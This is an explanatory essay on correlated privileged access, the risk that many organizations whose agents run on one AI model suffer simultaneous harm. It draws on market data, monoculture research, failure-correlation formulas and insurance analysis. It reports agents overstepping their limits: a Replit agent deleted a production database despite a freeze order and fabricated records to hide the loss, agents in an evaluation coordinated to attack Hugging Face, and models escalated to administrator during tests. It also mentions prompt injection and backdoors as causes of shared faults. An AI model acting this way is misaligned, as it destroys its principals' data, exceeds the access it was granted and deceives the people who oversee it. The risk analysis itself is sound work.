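# Correlated privileged access when one AI model serves many organizations

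## What does it mean for one AI model to hold access at many organizations?

Correlated privileged access is a possible weakness in the way organizations use AI agents. Companies, hospitals and public bodies let agents act on their computer systems, and many of those agents run on the same few AI models. Each organization decides what its own agent may do, but nobody decides how much access a model has across all of them. A fault in a shared model could appear at many organizations at once, and the damage would depend on the combined access they had granted.

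Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software firm each use an AI agent. The hospital's agent creates accounts for new nurses and resets forgotten passwords. The bank's agent monitors the payment servers at night, restarts them when they hang, and can read their configuration files, including the keys inside. The software firm's agent merges code changes and installs them on the machines that serve its customers. The three organizations have never dealt with one another, but their agents all run on the same model.

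Each organization has issued its agent a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act on a system. Each has also set a scope, which limits what the holder may do with that credential. The hospital's agent cannot open patient records, and the bank's agent cannot move money. These limits are careful, but the agents still have privileged access, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as changing systems, reading secrets or creating accounts. For example, the hospital's agent can create an account for a nurse, which another nurse cannot do.

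An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, tools, memory and permission checks, and either turns a line of output into a request to the hospital's system or blocks it. The three scaffolds may differ greatly: the hospital's might require human approval for every new account, while the software firm's might let the agent merge code once the tests pass. But all three organizations use the same snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model that a customer can choose to keep using. The snapshot belongs to a model family, the successive and differently sized models that one developer releases under one name, such as Anthropic's Claude. A provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, serves the snapshot to all three over the network.

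Security agencies have started to give advice on how a single organization should grant access to an AI agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asked how organizations should identify agents and authorize what they do. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one difficulty is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs. Those rights are hard to fix in advance because an agent's behaviour may change as it works and gathers information. In May the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries released guidance that lists privilege escalation, where an agent gains rights it wasn't given, among the risks. A hospital could follow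 all of this advice without learning what access the same model has at the bank.

### The argument in four steps

1. A few models hold privileged access at many organizations.
2. The copies of one model share their parameters, the numbers that training sets and that shape the model's behaviour. Often they also share an update channel, the route by which a supplier's changes reach its customers.
3. A common cause, meaning one event or defect that makes several systems fail together, can therefore affect many of the copies.
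4. So grants that look scattered can become something like a simultaneous foothold: access inside many organizations at once, from which someone or something can take further actions.

Step 1 could be wrong about how few models there are or about how privileged their access is, and both can be checked by counting. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) expected a small number of similar models to power many agents if trends continued, but noted that new developers had just produced cheaper models of the same standard. The access may also be less privileged than step 1 assumes, since an agent that drafts emails gives nobody much of a foothold.

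One objection to step 2 is that customers of one provider do not all run the same model version. Some keep an old snapshot while others upgrade. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, counts providers' maintenance of several model families with different failure modes as a mitigating factor. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, also complicate the step, because their copies can share every parameter but have no common update channel.

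Step 3 is easy to accept but not very informative, because it says "can", and surely some fault could affect some copies. People disagree about reach, the number of organizations in which one shared fault leads to harmful action. The main objection to a wide reach is that deployments differ. For example, an input that fools the model must first get to the hospital's agent, and even then the hospital's scaffold asks a human.

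Tightly limiting the credential's scope helps here too, though less than it seems to. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents that take consequential actions outside the intended scope of their deployment, after a hostile input or through errors that compound over many steps. The credential can still permit such an action, as when the hospital's agent uses its right to create accounts to create one for a stranger.

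Step 4 is the boldest claim. If one flaw made all three agents misbehave in the same week, the hospital's might delete accounts, the bank's restart healthy servers, and the software firm's merge broken code. All three organizations would be harmed, but nobody would gain a foothold unless the failures served a common end. That could happen either because an attacker was steering the agents or because the model itself tended toward the same end everywhere, as in what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a correlated automation failure. Someone who rejects step 4 may still accept the first three steps and the smaller conclusion that many organizations could suffer losses together, which would be enough to worry an insurer.

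### What could affect many copies at once

The possible common causes are quite different from one another:

- Training can leave a disposition in the parameters, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, and every copy then carries it.
- The model can have an accidental flaw, such as a kind of command that it regularly misreads.
- An attacker can find a malicious input that works on every copy, for instance a prompt injection: instructions that someone hides in material an agent reads, and that the agent then follows.
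- Someone can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.
- A provider can send out a bad update, or an intruder can take over the update channel and send one in the provider's name.

These causes can also combine. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) argued that agents with no lasting harmful goal may still become harmful together when something in their shared environment, such as a backdoor trigger, prompts them to. Anderson cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, coordinated through unintended channels and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. The incident is decent evidence that copies can misbehave together inside one developer's test, where they could read each other's messages and OpenAI had switched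 its monitoring off, but it is much weaker evidence that copies deployed at a hospital and a bank would do the same.

Some causes of correlated risk involve no defect in the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the abrupt withdrawal of a widely used model, which would change the risks of many businesses at once. It also lists the release of a more capable model, since new abilities can alter what an agent might do with access rights it already has, and weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A fault in the protocol could affect agents that run on different models.

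### Concentration is not correlation

Concentration means that many customers depend on one supplier, and correlation means that failures occur together more often than they would by chance. Either can exist without the other, although people often infer correlation from concentration.

If the three agents each make one serious mistake a year, on unrelated days and over unrelated documents, concentration is complete but there is almost no correlation. Correlation can also appear without concentration. Hammond and colleagues pointed to the large overlap in developers' training data and to the practice of training models on other models' output. Three organizations that bought from three different providers could share a blind spot for either reason. Market share therefore gives an idea of how far a common cause might spread, but is little help in estimating how likely one is.

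Correlated failure also differs from a chain reaction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common-mode failure, in which several services share a weakness and fail under similar conditions, from propagation, in which trouble in one service brings down another. It warns that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. Suppose the hospital in the example did buy software from the firm, and the firm's agent shipped a broken release that took down the hospital's systems. That would be propagation, because only one agent failed and the damage spread through an ordinary business relationship. If all three agents obeyed the same hidden instruction on the same morning, that would be common-mode failure, because they would fail together without anything having to spread between the organizations.

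### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than language models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming to describe a world in which nearly everyone used Microsoft's software. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argued that the worms Nimda and Slammer spread fast because each computer they reached was likely to be much like the last.

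They argued that redundancy protects against random faults, because another server can take over if one dies. It does little against an attack that can reach every machine, because the spare has the same vulnerability as the original. They therefore recommended diversification, meaning more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system. By the same reasoning, a bank that has a second copy of the same model check the first gains less safety than it may think.

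The report was contentious. Its publisher was a trade association that had already warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, and Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after co-writing it. Geer (2003) made the case again in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, which ran alongside a piece by Dave Aucsmith, and the magazine's introduction noted heated discussion about whether monocultures existed at all. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's announcement that it would add code-scrambling to Windows Vista to hinder worms and viruses. Geer took this as vindication, but the report had proposed a different remedy. Code-scrambling added some variety within Windows while leaving Windows dominant.

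*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) extends the idea from software to decisions. In its model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order, and each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The paper proves that, under two fairly natural conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms will rationally adopt, even though it leaves them worse off on average than if both had kept their evaluators. The problem arises for the firm that hires second. It has to take the runner-up from the same ranking its rival used, including any errors, whereas a separate ranking would have given it a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates.

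This result was surprising because it requires no attack or sudden shock. How much it matters is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They called it outcome homogenization when the same individuals get a bad result from every decision-maker they meet, and measured it as a ratio:

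observed rate of failure by all systems ÷ product of the systems' separate failure rates

If three screening systems each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject one applicant in a thousand. If they actually reject one in a hundred, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 10. A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together no more often than their separate rates imply.

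The researchers expected shared components to raise the ratio. Shared training data reliably did so on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that people adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results, which surprised them. Much depended on the method of adaptation: outcomes were more alike when developers left the model's parameters alone and trained only a small layer on top than when they adjusted the parameters themselves. This bears directly on step 3, since an organization that customizes an agent only through its prompts and tools also leaves the parameters alone. The analogy is loose, however, because the experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, an image model and a language model far simpler than anything that now runs an agent, and the outcomes were classifications, not actions.

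Hammond and colleagues turned to agents, describing the few underlying models as critical nodes in a network, with far more connections than the rest. They argued that the similarity of agents built on these models creates correlated risks of shared failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) called a similar problem inside one organization "monoculture collapse", where a single hostile prompt or unusual case can make all the agents fail together and their agreement then looks like confirmation. They assumed that the organization controls how all of its agents are set up, but no one has that control across the hospital, the bank and the software firm.

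Official assessments have since taken up the idea. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that flaws in dominant models could cause simultaneous failures in finance, cybersecurity and defence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) added that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gave the fullest account, explaining that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in fields such as healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. It also cautioned that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

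Most of this work concerns bad decisions, or services that stop or go wrong, and the 2026 passage is about faults. Credentials are a separate issue. Geer and colleagues came closest to addressing it, because a worm takes control of the machines it reaches, but the worm's author had to break in first, whereas an agent already has rights that the organization gave it on purpose. Adding up those rights across organizations would be hard because, as Bengio and colleagues observed, developers, regulators and policymakers all struggle to keep track of all the applications that a single model supports.

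## How many organizations rely on the same few models, and with what access?

There is good evidence that thousands of organizations pay the same AI provider. It is much harder to tell how many of them have given an agent privileged access, because outsiders can count payments but companies usually keep their agents' access rights private. The first step of the argument is that a few models hold privileged access at many organizations. The evidence that many organizations use the same few models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those models have privileged access.

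### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In that report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88 percent of businesses' API usage, meaning the use of models by other software over the network.

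In November 2025 Menlo asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published financial figures. The result is an estimate of dollars spent rather than of the number of deployments or organizations. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranked first.

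Measuring a provider's share by dollars gives a very different result from measuring it by organizations, because a few companies spend so much. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used data from Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, and found that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, if 99 small firms each spend $1,000 a year with provider A and one large firm spends $400,000 with provider B, provider B receives about 80 percent of the money, but a fault in provider A's model could affect 99 organizations.

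### Other ways of counting

Other estimates differ. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, published its own estimates of market share for September 2025. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave an earlier estimate of business usage. Ramp's index counts businesses instead of dollars. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that a business counts as an adopter in the index if Ramp observes it paying for an AI product during the month.

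| Measure | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated business spending (Tully and colleagues) | 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% |
| Estimated business usage (Menlo Ventures) | Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Market share (Langfuse) | September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% |
| Estimated business spending (Tully and colleagues) | November 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Businesses on Ramp that paid (Kharazian) | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |

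Langfuse and Menlo both put the three companies' combined share of the market at three quarters or more in late 2025, but they disagreed about who led it. Langfuse put Anthropic's share at 7 percent, and two months later Menlo put it at 40 percent, presumably because they were looking at different customers. The three companies' combined share fell from 90 percent in October 2024 to 76 percent in September 2025 in Langfuse's data, but rose from 69 percent in 2023 to 88 percent in 2025 in Menlo's estimates.

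The largest provider's share is a better measure of exposure to a fault in one provider's models than the combined share of three companies. By Menlo's estimates, the largest provider's share fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while the combined share rose. The leader can also change quickly. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, which also used Ramp's data.

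Of these measures, Ramp's count comes closest to measuring reach, because it counts each business once regardless of spending. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid some AI provider. The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses must have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI at all. It is unclear whether this overlap makes businesses safer. A company with two providers may be able to switch when one fails. But if it runs agents on both, a fault in either model can hurt it, and the other model protects it only if someone has set it up to check or replace the faulty one.

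Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, so 44.8 percent would be roughly 38,000 businesses paying Anthropic. But the sample isn't typical of the economy, because Ramp's customers skew toward startups and early adopters of technology, as SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) noted. This caveat is easily lost. For example, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described the September figure as covering "all businesses".

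A provider also sells several models, so even a customer count overstates how many organizations share one. In Kharazian's data, four product lines (Opus and Fable from Anthropic, and Sol and Astra from OpenAI) took 69.5 percent of AI spending on Ramp in October. But each line has had more than one version, and these models are expensive, so their share of use is probably lower than their share of spending.

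### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a better source of customer numbers than most surveys because companies can be sued over false statements in a share offering. Anthropic reported 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026). Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay $100,000 a year.

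The figure "thousands of organizations" is therefore measured if it means substantial customers of one provider. These customers don't necessarily rely on Claude for anything sensitive, since a company could pay $100,000 for chat assistants that never access its servers. The Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Use within a company is also uneven. SaaStr, citing the filing, reported that business users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged under $75 a month, while the top 5 percent of those who did use it spent roughly 20 times as much.

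Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) names SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers the company relies on. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft operate. An organization that buys Claude through a marketplace may have no direct account with Anthropic.

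The filing's risk factors, where a company tells investors what could go wrong, describe dangers close to that of shared access but don't state it directly. Anthropic warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Nolan also reported a warning that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements show that the provider considers harm at scale serious enough to disclose, but they are weak evidence about its likelihood, since a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list every danger it can identify.

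### Models inside purchased software

A company can also depend on a model that it never chose. Tully and colleagues found that businesses bought finished products for 76 percent of their AI uses in 2025, up from 53 percent a year earlier, and built the rest themselves. The seller picks the model and can usually change it later. Often the buyer's management doesn't pick the product either. Employees who started using a tool before their company bought it brought in 27 percent of spending on AI applications.

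Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, can edit many files at once and asks the user to approve the changes. According to Tully and colleagues, individual developers adopted it first and then brought it into their companies. Users can choose models from several developers or Cursor's own model, which the company built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A bank whose programmers use Cursor's own model therefore has a model derived from Qwen editing its code, even if the bank has never dealt with Alibaba.

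The same report shows how badly a survey could miss this. Large companies told Menlo that they were wary of Chinese open-weight models, which made up only about 1 percent of their API usage. Some of those companies presumably had developers using Cursor. A manager who answers a questionnaire about which models the company runs can only report the ones the manager knows about. (Cursor's further training may also have changed how its version of Qwen behaves, so it would be wrong to assume that every flaw in the original carries over.)

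Customer counts also miss indirect exposure. Anthropic sells a platform on which other companies build their own products, and Rijo gave the example of a retailer's customer service bot. If a software company builds an agent on Claude and sells it to 500 hospitals, the model gains access at all 500 through one Anthropic customer. Menlo's total for AI spending also leaves out AI features inside existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting products. The number of organizations exposed to a leading model is therefore probably higher than the number that pay for it, by an unknown amount.

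### Read, write and administrative access

An agent with read access can see information but cannot change it. Write access lets it change things, for instance by editing a file or committing code (saving a change to a project's shared record). Administrative access gives it control over the system itself, including accounts, settings and other users' permissions. Even read access can lead to harm. The bank's agent from the earlier example can read the keys in its servers' configuration files, and someone who obtained those keys could do whatever the keys permit.

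The most direct data available show which departments pay for AI. Kharazian reported that in October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. Most of the money probably goes to teams whose agents have write access, because coding agents usually need it to be useful. Anthropic's filing, for example, lists "committing code across production-scale codebases" among Claude Code's functions. But the spending data don't show whether an agent installs its own changes or writes only to a separate copy of the code, which a person reviews before it reaches any customer.

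Office work is harder to classify. Anthropic describes Claude Cowork, its agent for general business tasks, as reading files, navigating applications and carrying out multi-step workflows. An agent that works through an employee's applications presumably has much the same access as the employee. For most staff that means ordinary read and write access, but for a system administrator it could mean nearly full access.

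Menlo's survey is a reason for caution, because only 16 percent of deployments at large companies and 27 percent at startups counted as true agents, in which a model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. Most of the others ran a fixed sequence of steps around a single call to a model. Those figures are a year old and come from an investor, and the share is probably higher now. Tully and colleagues also estimated that companies spent $700 million in 2025 on AI tools for IT operations, which help run infrastructure and respond to failures, against $4 billion on coding. IT operations work is the most likely to require administrative rights, so the most dangerous kind of access may be limited to a fairly small part of the market.

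Some agents have enough access to delete a company's data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a live production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. The agent then made up about 4,000 records to hide the loss. The paper also cites an April 2026 Guardian report about an agent running on Claude that deleted a firm's entire database. Two cases are too few to estimate how often companies grant this much access.

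Agents can also end up with access that nobody gave them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password and used it to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These were tests of hacking ability, so the behaviour is less surprising than it would be in a hospital's account system. But it means that even a complete list of the rights companies had granted could understate what their agents can reach.

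There seems to be no public count of how many organizations have given administrative credentials to agents built on the same model family, and it isn't obvious who could produce one. A provider can see the requests its model makes but often can't tell what the credentials behind them permit. The organization that issued the credentials should know, but only for its own agents, and its records may be poor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

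### How much of the work do people supervise?

Broad access is less worrying if a person watches what the agent does with it. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for unattended agents by measuring how much AI use falls on Sundays. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday should account for close to a seventh (14.3 percent) of all tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure use. Sunday's share on Ramp was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

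This is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's account of a few hundred companies whose agents run day and night and supply most of the leading developers' revenue. Heavy spenders account for most token use, so if their agents never stopped, token use should stay high on Sundays. Stevens's evidence is more convincing on this point because it measures use directly.

However, it does not measure approval. An employee can start an agent on Tuesday morning, give it an administrator's credential, and go to a meeting while it works. An agent that responds to customer requests or failed software tests will also be less active at weekends because there are fewer of them, even if no person ever looks at its actions. Mills reported that Anthropic warned in a filing that autonomous work could move too fast for human reviewers to monitor, which suggests that supervision during office hours may not be enough.

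### Is "thousands" a measured number?

It depends on what the thousands are supposed to have done. That thousands of organizations pay one provider is measured, both in Anthropic's filing and in Ramp's payment records. That thousands run agents on one provider's models is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If 16 percent of Anthropic's 11,900 larger customers ran an agent, that would be about 1,900 organizations. But Menlo's 16 percent refers to deployments, and a large company has many of them. If each customer had ten deployments, and each deployment independently had a 16 percent chance of being an agent, the chance of having at least one would be:

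1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83 percent

That would bring the number to nearly 10,000. The assumptions are crude, and real deployments within a company are surely not independent, but the number would still be in the thousands if any one assumption were somewhat wrong.

The inference is weaker for administrative access. About one in six of those 11,900 customers would need to have given administrative credentials to an agent running on Claude for the total to reach 2,000. That seems believable given how much coding and IT work agents now do, but so does one in fifty, which would be only about 240 organizations before adding smaller customers and those that run Claude inside purchased software. Nobody has published the data that would settle the question. The number of organizations whose administrative agents all run on the same snapshot must be smaller, and is even more uncertain.

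Larger figures tend to be projections. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90 percent of purchases between businesses by 2028. Those agents would have a great deal of authority to spend money, but they could place orders without being able to create accounts or change servers.

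## Why do correlated failures differ from the same number of separate ones?

Correlation can make a disastrous year far more likely without changing the average amount of harm. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents on one model, and an average of 10 suffer serious harm each year. The number of firms is close to the crude estimate above for Anthropic's larger customers, but all the figures here are illustrative because nobody has measured how often such harm occurs or how strongly it is correlated.

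### Two ways to harm ten firms a year

If failures are independent, each firm has a 0.1 percent chance of harm in any year, whatever happens to the others. The average is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The standard deviation, which describes how far a typical year strays from the average, is

√(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3

In about three years out of four, between 7 and 13 firms are harmed. The probability that 100 are harmed in a single year is below one in 10⁶⁰.

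Suppose instead that all the harm comes from a shared fault. The fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, and when it does, each firm has a 10 percent chance of harm. The other firms escape, perhaps because their scaffolds block the harmful action. The average is still 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10 harmed firms a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no firm is harmed, and in the remaining year about 1,000 are. The standard deviation is about 100.

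An individual firm can't tell these situations apart, because its own risk is 0.1 percent a year in both. Past experience is also a poor guide, because the more dangerous situation looks safer most of the time. With the shared fault, there is a 90 percent chance of ten years in a row without a failure, whereas with independent failures the chance of even one such year is about 1 in 22,000.

In the shared-fault case, if one firm suffers harm, the chance that any other given firm suffers it in the same year rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. Yet the correlation between any two firms is only about 0.1, where 0 means that harm at one firm does not help predict harm at the other and 1 means that they always suffer harm together.

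The size of the worst year depends on reach, as the table shows for faults that all produce the same average.

| Source of harm | Average harmed per year | Standard deviation | Harmed when the fault occurs | Correlation between two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 3 | no shared fault | 0 |
| Fault in 10% of years, harming 1% of firms | 10 | 30 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Fault in 1% of years, harming 10% of firms | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
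| Fault in 0.1% of years, harming every firm | 10 | 316 | 10,000 | 1 |

Which row is closest to reality depends partly on how often copies of a model err together in experiments and partly on how many harmful actions local differences would stop.

### Why a larger group does not dilute a shared fault

A general formula lies behind the example. Let N be the number of agents. Each agent's yearly harm has the same variance, σ², which is the square of its standard deviation, and each pair of agents has the same correlation, ρ. To find the variance of a sum, add up the variances of its members and the covariances of all the ordered pairs. Here the covariance of each pair is ρσ². There are N variances and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and taking an average instead of a sum divides the variance by N²:

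Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from whatever is peculiar to each agent. It shrinks as N grows, because one agent's good year tends to offset another's bad one. The term ρσ² comes from what the agents share, including any fault that each new agent also has. It stays the same as N grows, because the number of pairs grows about as fast as N², which cancels the division by N².

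In the 10,000-firm example, ρσ² is about 1,100 times larger than the other term. Its square root is 1 percent, which is the 100 firms found above. Doubling the group to 20,000 firms would leave the figure at 1 percent, or 200 firms. With ρ at 0.1, failures in a group of any size average out no better than they would across about ten independent firms, because the limit is 1/ρ.

The formula assumes that all agents are equally variable and equally correlated, which real agents are not. Two agents on the same snapshot are probably more correlated than two from different model families. If only the correlations differ, the formula still holds with ρ replaced by the average correlation across all pairs. A group in which most pairs are uncorrelated can therefore be much safer than one would expect from its most correlated pairs.

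Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but wrote in a personal capacity, reached a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They used expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst years. In the example, the worst 1 percent of years average about 19 harmed firms if failures are independent and 1,000 if there is a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee proved that when agents share a foundation model, expected shortfall cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. This result is about the structure of their model. Their numbers, like those in the example, are illustrative, and they describe fitting them to real deployments as the central open problem.

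Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that the average would stay at 10. An attacker may gain more when more firms share a model, while the cost of developing the attack stays the same. A popular model could therefore attract more attempts, and the 1 percent chance of a shared fault would rise as more firms adopted it. But researchers also look harder for flaws in popular models, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that rapid patching and frequent rebuilding leave less time for losses from a hidden weakness to build up. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

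### Common-cause models in engineering

Reliability engineers met this problem in nuclear power stations, which install spare pumps and generators so that a single failure does little harm. The spares often share a design, a maintenance crew or a room that can flood. The beta-factor model, which engineers have used since the 1970s, divides each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from common causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from independent causes. The chance that two pumps both fail is then approximately:

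[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

If Q is 1 percent and β is zero, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If β is 10 percent, they fail about 11 times in 10,000, almost entirely because of βQ. Adding a third pump would cut the chance of all the pumps failing to one in a million if β is zero, but only to about 10 in 10,000 if β is 10 percent. Like ρσ² in the variance formula, βQ stays the same however many pumps are added. When failures are rare, β and ρ are roughly equal.

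The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component, so it suits two identical pumps in one room better than 10,000 firms with different scaffolds. The binomial failure rate model instead assumes that shocks arrive at random and that each component has a fixed chance of failing in each shock. Components can also fail independently. The shared-fault case above fits this model, with a 1 percent yearly chance of a shock, a 10 percent chance that each firm then fails, and no independent failures.

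Engineers estimate these quantities from long records of equipment failing together. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents, so the formulas can show which quantities matter but not how large they are.

### What insurers mean by accumulation risk

Correlation matters to insurers because they must pay every harmed firm they cover. They call the risk of many policies suffering losses from one cause accumulation risk. Suppose one insurer covers the 10,000 firms, charges each $2,000 a year, and pays $1 million to each harmed firm. It collects $20 million a year and pays out $10 million on average. If failures are independent, claims exceed a year's premiums about once in 600 years. With the shared fault, the insurer usually pays nothing, but a bad year costs about $1 billion, or 50 years of premiums. The fault has roughly a 40 percent chance of occurring within 50 years.

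Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from an agent that misfired at one company, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him as saying "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

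A thousand losses of $400,000 add up to the same amount as one loss of $400 million, but an insurer can't cap them as well. A policy's limit sets the most the insurer can lose on one customer, while a shared fault could lead many customers to claim up to their limits at once. If 10,000 firms each claimed $10 million, the total would be $100 billion.

CSIS describes a pool of firms that share a model as one large insured customer instead of a thousand small ones. That is true only if the firms' failures are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the pool behaves more like ten independent customers, which is still far too few for an insurer that assumed it had thousands.

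*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It treats dependence on a few foundation models as the one new problem of insurability. Other threats near the limit of what insurers will cover are more familiar. Deliberate wrongdoing, for example, has long been uninsurable. The evidence is mostly insurers' public statements about their products, so it shows how insurers present the risk, not what they would pay.

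*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the fullest account of where accumulation risk comes from. Besides the model providers, it includes:

- cloud companies, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that agents run on
- makers of widely used applications, such as Salesforce, where one vulnerability that could expose customer data affected every agent on its Agentforce platform
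- weaknesses common to the technology, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent
- unexpected behaviour when agents from different companies interact
- changes in the law, because one court ruling can make thousands of companies liable at once

Accumulation risk is broader than correlated privileged access, because a court ruling could ruin an insurer even if no agent misused its access. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that customers of different providers can also suffer correlated losses.

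More reassuringly, the study found that most application developers keep a backup with a second provider. A backup limits the damage from an outage, but it would not undo a harmful action that an agent had already taken. The study also found that attacks exploiting weaknesses common to the technology had so far appeared only in demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss.

### The $100 billion scenario

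*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. It could erase several trillion dollars of US economic output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors lost confidence. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, calls this a risk scenario, not a forecast. The study gives no probability for it, so readers can't calculate an expected loss from it.

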